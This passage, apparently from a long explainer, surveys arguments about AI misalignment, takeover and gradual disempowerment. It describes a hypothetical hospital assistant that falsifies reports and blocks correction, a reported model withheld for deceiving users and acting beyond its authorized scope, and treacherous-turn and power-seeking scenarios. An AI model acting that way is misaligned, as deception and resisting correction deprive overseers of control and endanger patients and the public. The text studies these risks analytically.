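Different kinds of failure need different repairs. Engineers can correct an outer failure by rewriting the reward. Rewriting it would not help with the green doors, because the reward was already right. The engineers would have to send the robot to some customers with red doors during training.

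### A hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital manager tells an AI assistant to cut costs by 10%. It sends patients home two days early. Some of them fall ill again and go to another hospital, so the cost of treating them never appears in the manager's budget, and the assistant meets its target.

On Russell's account, the assistant's objective leaves out the patients' health. We need more detail about the story to judge the assistant by the other definitions. The table covers three versions of the story and a fourth in which the assistant finds harmless savings.

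| Version | Good outcome? | Trying to do what the manager wants? | Accepts correction? | Fault on the principal-agent definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It thinks the manager would approve, and stops when told | No | Yes | Yes | Its objective omits the patients, and the manager cannot see what happens to them |
| It knows the manager would object, and falsifies its reports | No | No | No | Wrong objective and hidden information |
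| The manager knows about the patients and approves | No | Yes | Yes | None for the manager, but a wrong objective for the patients |
| It finds harmless savings, but blocks an update that it thinks contains an error | Yes, so far | Yes | No | The manager cannot check its reason |

In the first two versions, the budget looks the same and the same patients suffer. The first assistant needs to know more about what the manager wants, whereas the second already knows and needs a different goal. In the third version, the assistant is obedient and easy to correct, and making it more obedient or easier to correct would not help the patients. Someone worried about takeover would be more concerned about the second and fourth versions, even though the fourth has hurt nobody, because the manager can no longer change what the assistant does.

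The table does not show how the assistant came to behave this way. Its developers may have rewarded it only for savings, which is an outer failure. Or they may have penalised harm to patients as well, but trained it only in hospitals where early discharge was harmless. It could then have learned to send people home early whatever the effect. In that case, changing the reward would not help unless the developers also trained it on frailer patients.

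### How loosely researchers use the word

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, shows how unsettled the term "alignment" is. The reviewers searched a large database for computer science papers on value alignment up to November 2023. After screening, they kept 128 of the 734 results and added 44 papers from the bibliographies, for a total of 172. One person labelled passages in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions by topic and grouped the labels into themes, then did the same for the full text of 85 papers.

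The review found that definitions were diverse and often shallow, and that some papers gave none. Some papers define alignment as coordinating objective functions, probably because of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' work on assistance games. Others define it as matching norms to values, or state a broad goal without indicating how to reach it. Papers also use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. Usage in the field as a whole may be even looser, since the screening favoured papers that at least tried to define value alignment.

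Autonomy was among the most prominent reasons researchers gave for working on alignment. They worried that autonomous systems would be unpredictable, resist correction or change what people value. Superintelligence also came up often, and about a quarter of the 172 papers cite Bostrom. That share is only a rough guide to how many papers were motivated by superintelligence, because a paper can cite Bostrom to disagree with him. McKinlay and colleagues conclude that superintelligence has been an influential idea but does not represent most of the problem. They propose their own definition of value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines.

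In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers that cite at least one of four influential works on training AI with human feedback. Most of the 94 do not define values and rely on preferences instead. The reviewers had assumed that papers on value alignment would discuss values, so the first draft of their questionnaire did not ask whether a paper defined them. They added the question when they saw how few did.

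### Alignment as a test result

AI companies now also use "alignment" for a property they test before releasing a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that a new OpenAI model did poorly on tests of how well it adheres to what people would like it to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. According to Jain, it was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools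 and services even when this might be unsafe.

These tests don't correspond to any single definition. Avoiding deception is one requirement for corrigibility, although Soares and colleagues meant deception of a machine's programmers, not its users. A model that goes ahead without asking may be trying to help, so it could fail the test and still be aligned in Christiano's sense. The tests measure behaviour, which may look the same whether a model is overeager or has aims of its own. Like LaCroix, OpenAI treats alignment as a matter of degree, but the company itself decides how much alignment is enough.

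A treacherous turn of the kind Bostrom described would defeat such tests, but GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved while its developer could still withhold it.

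## What the alignment framing kept from earlier accounts and what it changed

An account of machine takeover has to explain where the machines' power comes from, why they would use it against people, how people lose control and what to do about it. The main writers give these answers:

| Writer | Source of power | Reason to act against people | Path to loss of control | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
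| Butler | People build, feed and keep improving the machines | None, and he expects kind treatment | Dependence grows day by day | Destroy every machine |
| Turing | Machines outthink people | Not given | Not described | Perhaps turn off the power at strategic moments |
| Good | Machines design better machines | Bad motivation, whose origin he does not explain | People take the machine's advice until it controls its own off switch | Give it the aim of serving people |
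| Wiener | Speed, and the jobs people hand over | Its purpose is not the one people really wanted | People learn too late that they should stop it | Get the purpose right, or keep the means to interfere |
| Bostrom | A sudden jump gives one machine a decisive lead | Its goal omits what people value, and most goals reward gaining resources | It behaves well until it is strong enough to win | Give it a good goal before it becomes powerful |
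| Russell | Skill at making decisions, plus access to the internet | Its objective omits things people care about | It resists any correction that would interrupt its task | Build machines that are unsure of their objective and learn it from people |

The accounts differ most on why machines would act against people. Butler and Turing give no reason, and Good only outlines one. Accounts from Wiener onwards attribute it to a mistake in the machine's purpose.

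### Harm without malice

Butler's machines already had no malice and no reason to harm anyone. In the alignment framing, Bostrom's and Russell's machines also bear no ill will, but they do have a reason to harm people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) points out that a machine that does not hate people can still find it useful to harm them if they threaten its objective or compete with it for resources.

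For the same reason, the alignment framing no longer required machines to be conscious. Someone certain that machines feel nothing can still accept that a chess robot will act to keep itself switched on.

Alignment writers kept the idea of an opponent. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking machines with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A machine with the wrong objective might work against the people cleaning up after it. A design error may therefore lead to something quite unlike an ordinary engineering failure such as a bridge collapse, where the wreckage stays put while engineers investigate.

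### Species and designers

Butler asked what kind of creature would succeed humanity in "the supremacy of the earth", and answered that people were building it themselves. Unlike Butler, alignment writers do not think of machines as a rival species, but many still compare species to explain why ability brings power. They argue that the fate of chimpanzees depends on humans because humans are more intelligent, and that humans should therefore be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves.

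Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control much of the process that produces advanced AI. Alignment research depends on that control, because there would be no point in studying how to design machines we couldn't influence.

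The alignment framing kept a weaker form of the premise that machines will be more capable than people. Good and Bostrom imagined a machine that surpasses people at practically everything. Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that beat the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Wiener relied on an even weaker premise in 1960, when he wrote that machines can outperform people at a task by being faster, without being more intelligent.

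The remedies changed more. Destroying machines, locking them up and turning off their power all deal with machines that already exist. Good, Wiener and the alignment writers want to change the machine while people are building it, so, unlike Butler, they can recommend that the work continue.

### The dispute about continuity

Burden and colleagues call the alignment problem a refinement of older fears, meaning that researchers adapted those fears to modern technology. They describe the speculations of Good, Vinge and others as the problem's "nascent stirrings". Butler influenced both Turing and Wiener, who cite him, but they took from him the prediction that machines might take control. The explanation of why this would be bad came later.

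In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) finds that the arguments changed again after *Superintelligence*. He identifies three features of Bostrom's argument: alignment is the source of the risk, AI improves in a sudden jump, and existential catastrophe is the likely result. Later writers dropped some of these. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, for example, still worry about alignment but think that misaligned machines could take control of the future from humans without a sudden jump. Other writers worry about risks unrelated to alignment, such as criminals misusing AI or AI making war between great powers more likely. Adamczewski would like people who prioritize AI to say which argument persuades them.

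Carlsmith sees some drift but thinks the "basic thrust" has stayed "pretty constant". The argument is that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives are bad, might by default have reasons to disempower people. He has never considered a sudden jump essential to it.

The two are partly discussing different claims. In his summary, Carlsmith describes what machines might have reason to do, which is a weaker claim than that catastrophe is likely. The weaker claim could hold without a sudden jump, though a jump could still matter to how likely catastrophe is.

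### What gradual progress would change

In Bostrom's argument, the jump in capability gives one machine its decisive lead, makes a treacherous turn plausible and leaves people no time to learn by trial and error. The Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel entered the field because *Superintelligence* had convinced him. By the time of the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he thought an existential accident was roughly a tenth as likely as he once had.

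One of Garfinkel's main objections concerns what he calls the "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI has little effect on the world for years and then, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a single system with roughly the abilities of a human. Good's intelligence explosion starts only after this jump. Garfinkel says the classic writers argued at length for the explosion but largely took the jump for granted. He put the chance of a jump on the scale they imagined below 10%, though he called the number somewhat made up.

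If progress is gradual, the first system that can do everything a person can will arrive in a world full of machines that already do most things better than people. Garfinkel expects people to have seen milder versions of any serious fault by then. His example is a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Researchers could study this trick at no risk to anyone. They could also test fixes on weak systems, adjust any fixes that stop working on stronger ones, and use some AI systems to inspect others.

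Garfinkel replies to the treacherous turn argument that children lie long before they are good at it, and he expects much the same of machines. Even if each deceptive system had a 90% chance of escaping notice, the chance that 50 independent systems all escaped would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This calculation may not apply to 50 copies of one model, which may all escape notice for the same reason. Burden and colleagues warn that the ability to deceive might jump even if other abilities rise steadily.

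The case of GPT-6.1 Astra fits Garfinkel's expectation that milder failures come first. But trial and error requires correcting faults as well as noticing them. Carlsmith agrees that people will probably get "warning shots" from weaker systems, and doubts that these will be enough. If developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. Suppose a model tells 100 lies during testing and the testers catch 60. If training removes every lie of the kinds they caught, they will find none in the next test, and the developers may think the problem is solved although the other 40 remain.

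We can separate the two sides of this disagreement with a simple calculation. Suppose a repair takes six months to develop and has a 20% chance of working, whatever happened in earlier attempts. If ten years pass between the first visible fault and the point where people can no longer correct the machines, there is time for 20 attempts. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

If only one year passes, there is time for two attempts, and the chance that at least one works falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. But if each attempt has only a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18 even with 20 attempts.

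Garfinkel's argument is mainly about the number of repair attempts, and Carlsmith's first reply is about the chance that each one works. The calculation understates Garfinkel's case because people learn from failed repairs, so later attempts should do better. But it also overstates his case, because gradual progress can still be fast. Carlsmith points out that AI could improve very quickly while following earlier trends, and trial and error needs time more than it needs smooth progress.

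People also have to be willing to wait for a repair. Garfinkel thinks we are much better off seeing climate change coming than waking up one day to a different climate. Carlsmith notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. But he also notes that accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States, and that people have largely refrained from human cloning. He does not think machines that seek power would necessarily get it.

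### Takeover without a single winner

Gradual progress also makes it less likely that one machine will get far ahead of all the others. Carlsmith replies that this may not help people much. No single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how humans run it. Similarly, many misaligned machines could compete with each other and leave people with no say. This version of the argument depends on the gap between machines and people, rather than the gap between the best machine and its nearest rival.

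This removes the need for a decisive lead, but it requires the faults to be widespread, since otherwise people could use well-behaved machines to restrain the others. Carlsmith accepts that future defences against misbehaving AI may be much better than today's, partly because AI will help to run them.

He also has to explain how machines get power if none can simply seize it. He imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. Anyone who refuses their help loses to someone who accepts it, so people give them more and more influence, even though the chimpanzees would take power if they saw a good opportunity. This is closer to Cade's governments, which cannot do without their machines, than to Bostrom's machine that suddenly takes over. Later alignment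 writers have dropped the jump, and in doing so have brought back part of the older explanation of how machines gain power.

People still disagree about whether the argument for takeover depends on a sudden jump in AI progress. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion) discusses reviews of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several reviewers thought the book's argument needed a jump, because otherwise people could apply what they had learned from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that gradual progress would save us. To justify such a strong title, they have to show that practically every repair would fail, however many attempts people had.

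Misaligned machines could therefore take over without a sudden jump, but without one it is much harder to argue that they probably will. Garfinkel compares the classic argument to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. These flaws do not show that the theorem is false, and somebody may be able to fix them, but the theorem remains unproven until then.

### A problem for computer scientists

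If the fear is simply that machines will succeed us, an engineer can do nothing about it except not build them. How to make a machine accept correction when its objective is wrong is a more definite question. One researcher can prove a theorem about it and another can find a case the theorem does not cover, as happened with the off-switch game. Burden and colleagues describe how the field moved in the 2000s from speculation to using tools from decision theory. After 2014 it attracted more researchers and money, and experiments became more common.

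Many machine learning researchers were slow to accept the classic arguments. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that this was partly because the arguments had so little to do with the researchers' own work. As he remembers it, the chapter of *Superintelligence* on giving machines goals spends only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, the training by reward that they used. Russell's version was easier for them to take up because they already wrote objective functions and knew that a system could score well by doing something silly.

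### Who builds the machines, and for whom

Critics think this gain had a drawback. In a 2017 post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, Roff reports asking people in AI what they meant by a "value-aligned" system. They typically said that such a system followed its user's values, although Russell had written about the values of the human race. Roff imagines an app designed to be your best friend, which decides that you are stressed and cancels meetings you need to attend. The result would be far worse if the user hated other people and the app learned to act on that hatred.

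A reader replied under the post that most people care about others, so an app that harmed them would fail by its own user's standards. This is a good answer for most users but not for the one who hates people. It also doesn't address Roff's larger point that somebody has to choose whose preferences count. Roff considers this a political choice that people already face with software used in criminal sentencing, housing applications and job interviews.

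Elkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, notes that the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener liked, takes the point of view of the person who casts the spell. Elkus contrasts it with a story about Jessica, a teenager with an old laptop who cannot afford security software and has no time to learn about the free alternatives. Intruders end up recording her through her own camera. Security products suit people like Jessica badly because computer security developed to protect armies and large organisations from well-funded enemies. Nobody in her story set out to harm her or gave a machine the wrong goal.

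Elkus does not think asking who designs a technology and who benefits from it can replace Wiener's question. Asking this assumes that the technology will do what somebody wants, which Wiener doubted. A company might build a machine for its own benefit and then lose control of it.

Some of the older writers paid more attention to who would be in charge. Good proposed United Nations control because he feared that several machines would come into conflict, and Wiener considered the interests of missile companies. By contrast, the basic assistance game has no term for the company that owns the robot or for a competitor about to release a cheaper one. Researchers can add more people to the model, but the model does not determine whom they should include.

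Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence gives, whether or not it escapes human control. For instance, superintelligence could make dangerous technologies much easier to create. Nielsen thinks that the focus on machines that go rogue has led people who find that idea implausible to dismiss the whole risk, and that much alignment work, though well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

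A machine that understands and follows instructions is a better product. Carlsmith himself expects developers not to release obviously useless systems, so a method that makes a system more obedient may also make it worth releasing. Whether alignment research does more harm than good then depends on what companies would do without it. It brings the danger closer if they would otherwise hold back an unreliable system, but it makes the system safer if competition would lead them to release it anyway.

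## Loss of control without a misaligned machine

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if researchers solved intent alignment, so that every AI system tried to do what its operator wanted and none resisted its off switch. They see the danger in the companies, governments and other institutions that operate these systems, since such institutions look after people partly because they need them.

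### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions need people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a song or a religion needs people to pass it on.
2. This need gives people influence, because an institution that treats them too badly loses their labour, taxes or consent.
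3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in these roles.
4. Institutions that keep using people lose ground to those that don't.
5. The surviving institutions can prosper without looking after people, so they gradually stop doing so.
6. By the time people object, they no longer have anything to withhold.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. *Position*, a version of the argument written for the machine learning conference ICML, claims that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. This is too strong, since many states support severely disabled people whose labour they will never need, out of compassion or respect for the law. But the argument can still hold with the weaker premise that institutions have stayed aligned largely because they needed people, and that compassion alone would protect people less reliably.

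The economic drift is the most familiar. People first lose their jobs, and later their part in economic decisions. Culture could drift as well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise rather critical set of notes, praises the observation that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. A religion that forbade eating, for example, would soon die out. If machines did the work and spread the ideas, a harmful belief might no longer weaken the society that held it. In politics, Kulveit and colleagues expect an efficient bureaucracy run by AI that leaves citizens little room to take part.

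Each drift can speed up the others. People normally use one institution to restrain another, as when voters make a government regulate a company. But a company without a wage bill has more money for lobbying, and a government that depends on that company's taxes has a reason to listen to it. Both can use AI to influence what voters believe, which makes it harder for voters to agree on a response.

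The newer argument revives Butler's fear of dependence. Butler's machines were kind because they needed people, but in the newer argument the danger begins when that need ends.

### A state that no longer taxes wages

Imagine a government that collects 100 billion a year, 80 from taxes on wages and 20 from companies. If half the workers strike for a year, it loses 40% of its revenue, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. Now suppose AI does most of the work. The government collects 150 billion, 10 from wages and 140 from companies that run AI systems. The same strike costs it 5 billion, or about 3%.

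The citizens may well be richer than before, because the government can afford to pay them a generous income, and they can still vote. But the government pays them by choice, and it has more to fear from a few companies moving abroad than from all its workers going on strike.

Some oil-rich countries are already in a similar position. Governments funded by oil can neglect their citizens' skills and opinions, and many do. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, is an exception. But even an oil state needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A state with capable robots might not need human police or soldiers either.

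### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano described another slow loss of control in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well when people can quickly measure the result. An AI system can try thousands of ways to persuade someone to vote for a candidate and keep whatever works. The same method can't help that person decide whether the candidate would make society better, because the result comes too late and is too hard to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap in performance between these two kinds of task.

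Police forces might use AI to bring down complaints and raise people's sense of security. At first this may mean better policing. Eventually the easiest way to improve these figures will be to hide failures and suppress complaints. People will notice some of these problems and choose better measures, but as the system becomes more complex they will have to hand that job to AI too, and judge it by yet another measure. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

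He presents this as a result of failing to solve intent alignment, so it does not yet show people losing control to obedient machines. A police chief who wants less crime would not want a system that hides it. But a chief may care mainly about keeping the job and be happy if complaints fall. The system then does what the chief wants, and the public loses a way of finding out that the police are failing.

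In the AXRP interview, Christiano also explains why people might be unable to stop relying on AI. He imagines people having delegated nearly everything to 100 billion AI workers. By then people have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers are powerful enough to stop them from trying to take it back.

### Companies that cannot slow down

The AI researcher Andrew Critch is more concerned with competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that does a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. The most automated ones trade increasingly with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. Countries that regulate them strictly lose business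 to countries that don't. By the time people want to stop these companies, they depend on them for basic needs.

Critch tells the story three times. In one version, companies automate managers before engineers. In another, they automate engineers first. In the third, the banks automate as well. The ending is the same each time because the pressure to compete is the same. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Making one company behave better may change little, because others will take its place.

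Critch's ending is harder to explain. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen until people die out, but a machine that served its shareholders would preserve the oxygen they need. Critch also says the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters left over from training, which sounds like ordinary misalignment.

Competition can remove human supervision even when no machine is misaligned. Suppose two shipping companies each have a perfectly obedient AI manager, and each board must decide whether to review the manager's decisions. Reviewing catches mistakes but takes time.

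| | B reviews | B stops reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| A stops reviewing | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

Each board earns more by giving up its reviews, whatever the other does. So both stop reviewing and end up with 7 instead of 10, because neither gains a speed advantage and nobody catches the mistakes. The managers have followed every instruction. An enforceable agreement between the boards would solve this problem, but a better manager would not. Critch therefore wants both aligned systems and less destructive competition.

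The same pressure appears in Cade's argument about rival governments, but Cade expected it to produce a single dictatorship. Nobody is in charge of Critch's production web, which makes the web harder to stop because there is no ruler to overthrow or persuade.

### Collapse without a takeover

A society could also break down before machines gained control of it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a single superintelligence that can reach almost everything causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which many systems each do smaller harm to part of society. Damage in one part makes the others more fragile, until some event brings the society down.

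Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Automation has put many people out of work, fake videos have made it hard to know what to believe, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust the authorities enough to cooperate with them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

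Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent. Trade and communication also helped countries share vaccines, and survivors of a collapse might rebuild.

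The accumulative hypothesis and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse because both are slow, but they end differently. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with failing power grids and a ruined economy. In Kulveit's, the economy may be working extremely well, though not for people, so someone watching for blackouts and market crashes could miss that outcome completely.

### Obedient machines in the wrong hands

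An obedient machine can be dangerous because of who gives it orders. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a deadly virus. Aum Shinrikyo, a real Japanese cult, gained more than 10,000 recruits, and some of its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. Their attacks killed dozens of people but had limited success. Nielsen worries that AI could supply the competence that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

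Developers can train a system to refuse such requests. Nielsen doubts this will be enough, because armies and some open-source groups will not want the same restrictions, and restrictions can be cheap to remove. He cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, in which a few hundred dollars' worth of retraining made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

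Wide access to powerful AI is much more dangerous if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that some technology is both cheap to make and capable of destroying civilisation. AI could help people find such a technology sooner. Nielsen thinks the hypothesis is probably true but admits that nobody can prove it yet.

This is why Nielsen complains that alignment research can bring disaster closer. Companies have a good reason to pay for alignment, but much less reason to pay for defences against the technologies their machines might help create, so the defences may fall behind. He concedes that society usually deals with new dangers as they appear, and he expects this to work for AI in the short term.

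A government or company could also use obedient machines to seize power for itself. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes changed sides, but obedient machines would keep following orders. If alignment means obedience to the operator, better alignment makes this danger worse. Measures against it may conflict with measures against misuse, since giving everyone access to powerful AI makes it harder for one group to dominate but easier for a cult to get help causing harm.

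When AI is misused or concentrates power in a few hands, people have not lost control of it in the strict sense, because somebody can still switch the machines off. Misuse and concentrated power are alternatives to the alignment account of existential risk. If they are the main danger, the urgent question is who controls the machines and what those people may use them for.

### Would aligned advisers warn us?

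A common reply to Kulveit is that aligned AI would help people notice the drift and stop it. Anyone could ask an excellent AI adviser whether a new law would weaken their influence, and these advisers could help millions of people agree on a response. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that people could deal with these problems as they emerge, whereas a coup may leave no time to react. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish or incompetent.

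Delegating decisions does not by itself make people powerless. A patient can let a surgeon decide how to operate and still have power, as long as the patient can find another surgeon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

But people may find it harder to take decisions back the longer they delegate them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person whose adviser can only talk. Following the advice today increases the weight it carries tomorrow. Suppose a minister's adviser determines 20% of the minister's decisions at first, and each year takes over a tenth of those that remain. After ten years it determines

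1 − 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

or 72% of them, although the minister was free to ignore the advice on every occasion. A good adviser might warn the minister about this, and the model does give credit for benevolent advice. So the result does not show that advisers are harmful, but it does show that freedom to refuse each piece of advice is a weak guarantee of control over many years.

Coordination is a bigger difficulty. The two shipping boards could understand their situation perfectly and still stop reviewing. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that companies and states coordinate better than individuals, so they may gain more from AI even if everyone has a loyal assistant. It argues that such assistants are still worth having, but that people also need a state that protects their power. The assistants may be least useful when that state is the problem.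 A law-abiding assistant could tell citizens that their government no longer answers to them and then refuse to help with an illegal protest.

### Is the drift itself misalignment?

Someone might accept all this and still call it an alignment problem. If we treat a ministry as a system, then one that stops serving citizens is misaligned in the ordinary sense, because its aim differs from theirs. Even if we don't, MIRI's broad definition of alignment counts any bad outcome as a failure.

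The description is fair, but it supports Kulveit's main point. Retraining the ministry's software will not help if the software already does what the minister wants. People would have to change the ministry, through elections, courts or a different tax system.

Corrigibility may help more. A commenter in *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* claims that it would solve exactly this sort of problem. If machines helped people stay able to correct both the machines and the institutions that use them, the drift could be reversible. But this depends on whose corrections the ministry's machine accepts. If it accepts them only from the minister, it can be perfectly corrigible while citizens lose all influence over it.

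### Owners, voters and resistance

People may also keep control through the law. In an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, Wiblin asks whether people would be disempowered if they owned all the AI systems and received the profits. A government could tax those profits or give every citizen shares.

Owning shares would protect people's incomes, at least at first. It would protect their control only if owners could still tell what their property was doing and courts still enforced their decisions. In Christiano's story, investors own ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Most people today also own far too little to live on, so somebody would have to redistribute shares while voters could still insist on it.

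Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both describe societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Their accounts include feedback that worsens the trend but none that slows it. In reality people join movements, change their minds and fight back. Jedlička even expects that anticipation of very powerful AI could cause major upheaval before the technology arrives.

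This is a strong objection to treating the drift as inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect people to win, because the argument is that their means of resistance will lose force. A general strike, for example, works only while the state needs workers. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is hardest to see.

### What would count as evidence

The argument predicts that labour's share of income will fall as AI replaces workers. In the United States, the share has declined since about 2000, but much of that decline came before AI could replace many workers.

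A falling labour share therefore fits the argument but does not confirm it. The fall can have causes unrelated to AI, and it does not measure political influence. A better test would compare countries or regions. If governments became less responsive where the share fell most, and other likely causes did not explain the difference, Kulveit's second step would look much stronger. If they remained just as responsive, the argument would be hard to sustain.

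Researchers could also measure how many important decisions institutions delegate without review. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) begins to look for patterns of disempowerment in people's real use of AI, and distinguishes disempowerment from deference. The paper predicts that teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone before AI competes with people directly. The teams' work could begin to drift from human values while people are still employed.

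An institution could test how well reviewers supervise a machine by planting known errors among its decisions. If reviewers caught 90 out of 100 planted errors in one year and only 40 out of 100 three years later, their supervision would have weakened, even if the machine had become more accurate. Counting how often reviewers overrule the machine is not enough, because they may overrule it less simply because it has improved.

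The most direct test is whether institutions can take a task back when they want to. If they often do so without too much difficulty, people have delegated the work without losing control. If they fail because the machine hides information or blocks the change, that supports the alignment account. If the machine cooperates but the institution gives up because it has no trained staff left or would lose to a competitor, that supports Kulveit and Critch.

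## Do AI systems have objectives in the sense the argument needs?

Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it will have the same goal tomorrow as today and chooses its actions to serve that goal. The alignment account of takeover similarly assumes that an advanced AI system pursues one stable objective across situations, including those unlike any in its training.

The argument's assumption that AI systems have objectives is a strong one. A system's choices have to be consistent with one another, and they have to favour some state of the world, such as one with a large number of paperclips, rather than just a way of behaving. The objective also has to guide the system's actions, not only its stated preferences.

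A system could do great harm without a lasting goal, for example by pursuing a bad one only while it was running a power station. But a treacherous turn requires a goal that lasts from the safety test until the machine is strong enough to win, so a system whose goals changed with its surroundings would be unlikely to carry one out.

### The money pump

The usual theoretical reason to expect stable objectives is that inconsistent choices leave an agent worse off. Philosophers illustrate this with the money pump. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, and will pay 10 pence to exchange a drink for one they like better. If they start with a glass of water, a trader can give them coffee for the water and 10 pence, then tea for the coffee and 10 pence, then the original water for the tea and 10 pence. They now have the same glass of water and 30 pence less, and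 after a hundred rounds they will have lost £30.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley reconstructs the argument that AI researchers have built on such examples. In the version Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out, one strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument then runs:

1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to choose dominated strategies.
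2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not choose dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI can therefore be represented as maximising expected utility.

People who defend step 1 often cite a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It states that an agent can be represented in this way if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
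- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

Thornley points out that the theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. To get from the theorem to step 1, one needs a money pump that works against anyone who breaks the theorem's conditions. The pump works against the tea drinker, who breaks transitivity, but completeness is harder to defend.

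In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a "preferential gap" between the two, and their preferences are incomplete.

A trader can try to exploit this. The person could take the egg with the dollar, but chooses the album, which they don't consider worse. The trader then offers the egg without the dollar for the album, and the person may accept. They end up with only the egg when they could have had the egg and a dollar.

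They can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down, so they would keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule protects an agent from every money pump against incompleteness. The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices.

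A machine could therefore avoid sure losses without having a utility function. This is a good objection to the claim that advanced AI must mathematically become a maximiser, but it is only limited reassurance, because an agent that can't rank some options against each other may still be quite ruthless in pursuing its other preferences.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

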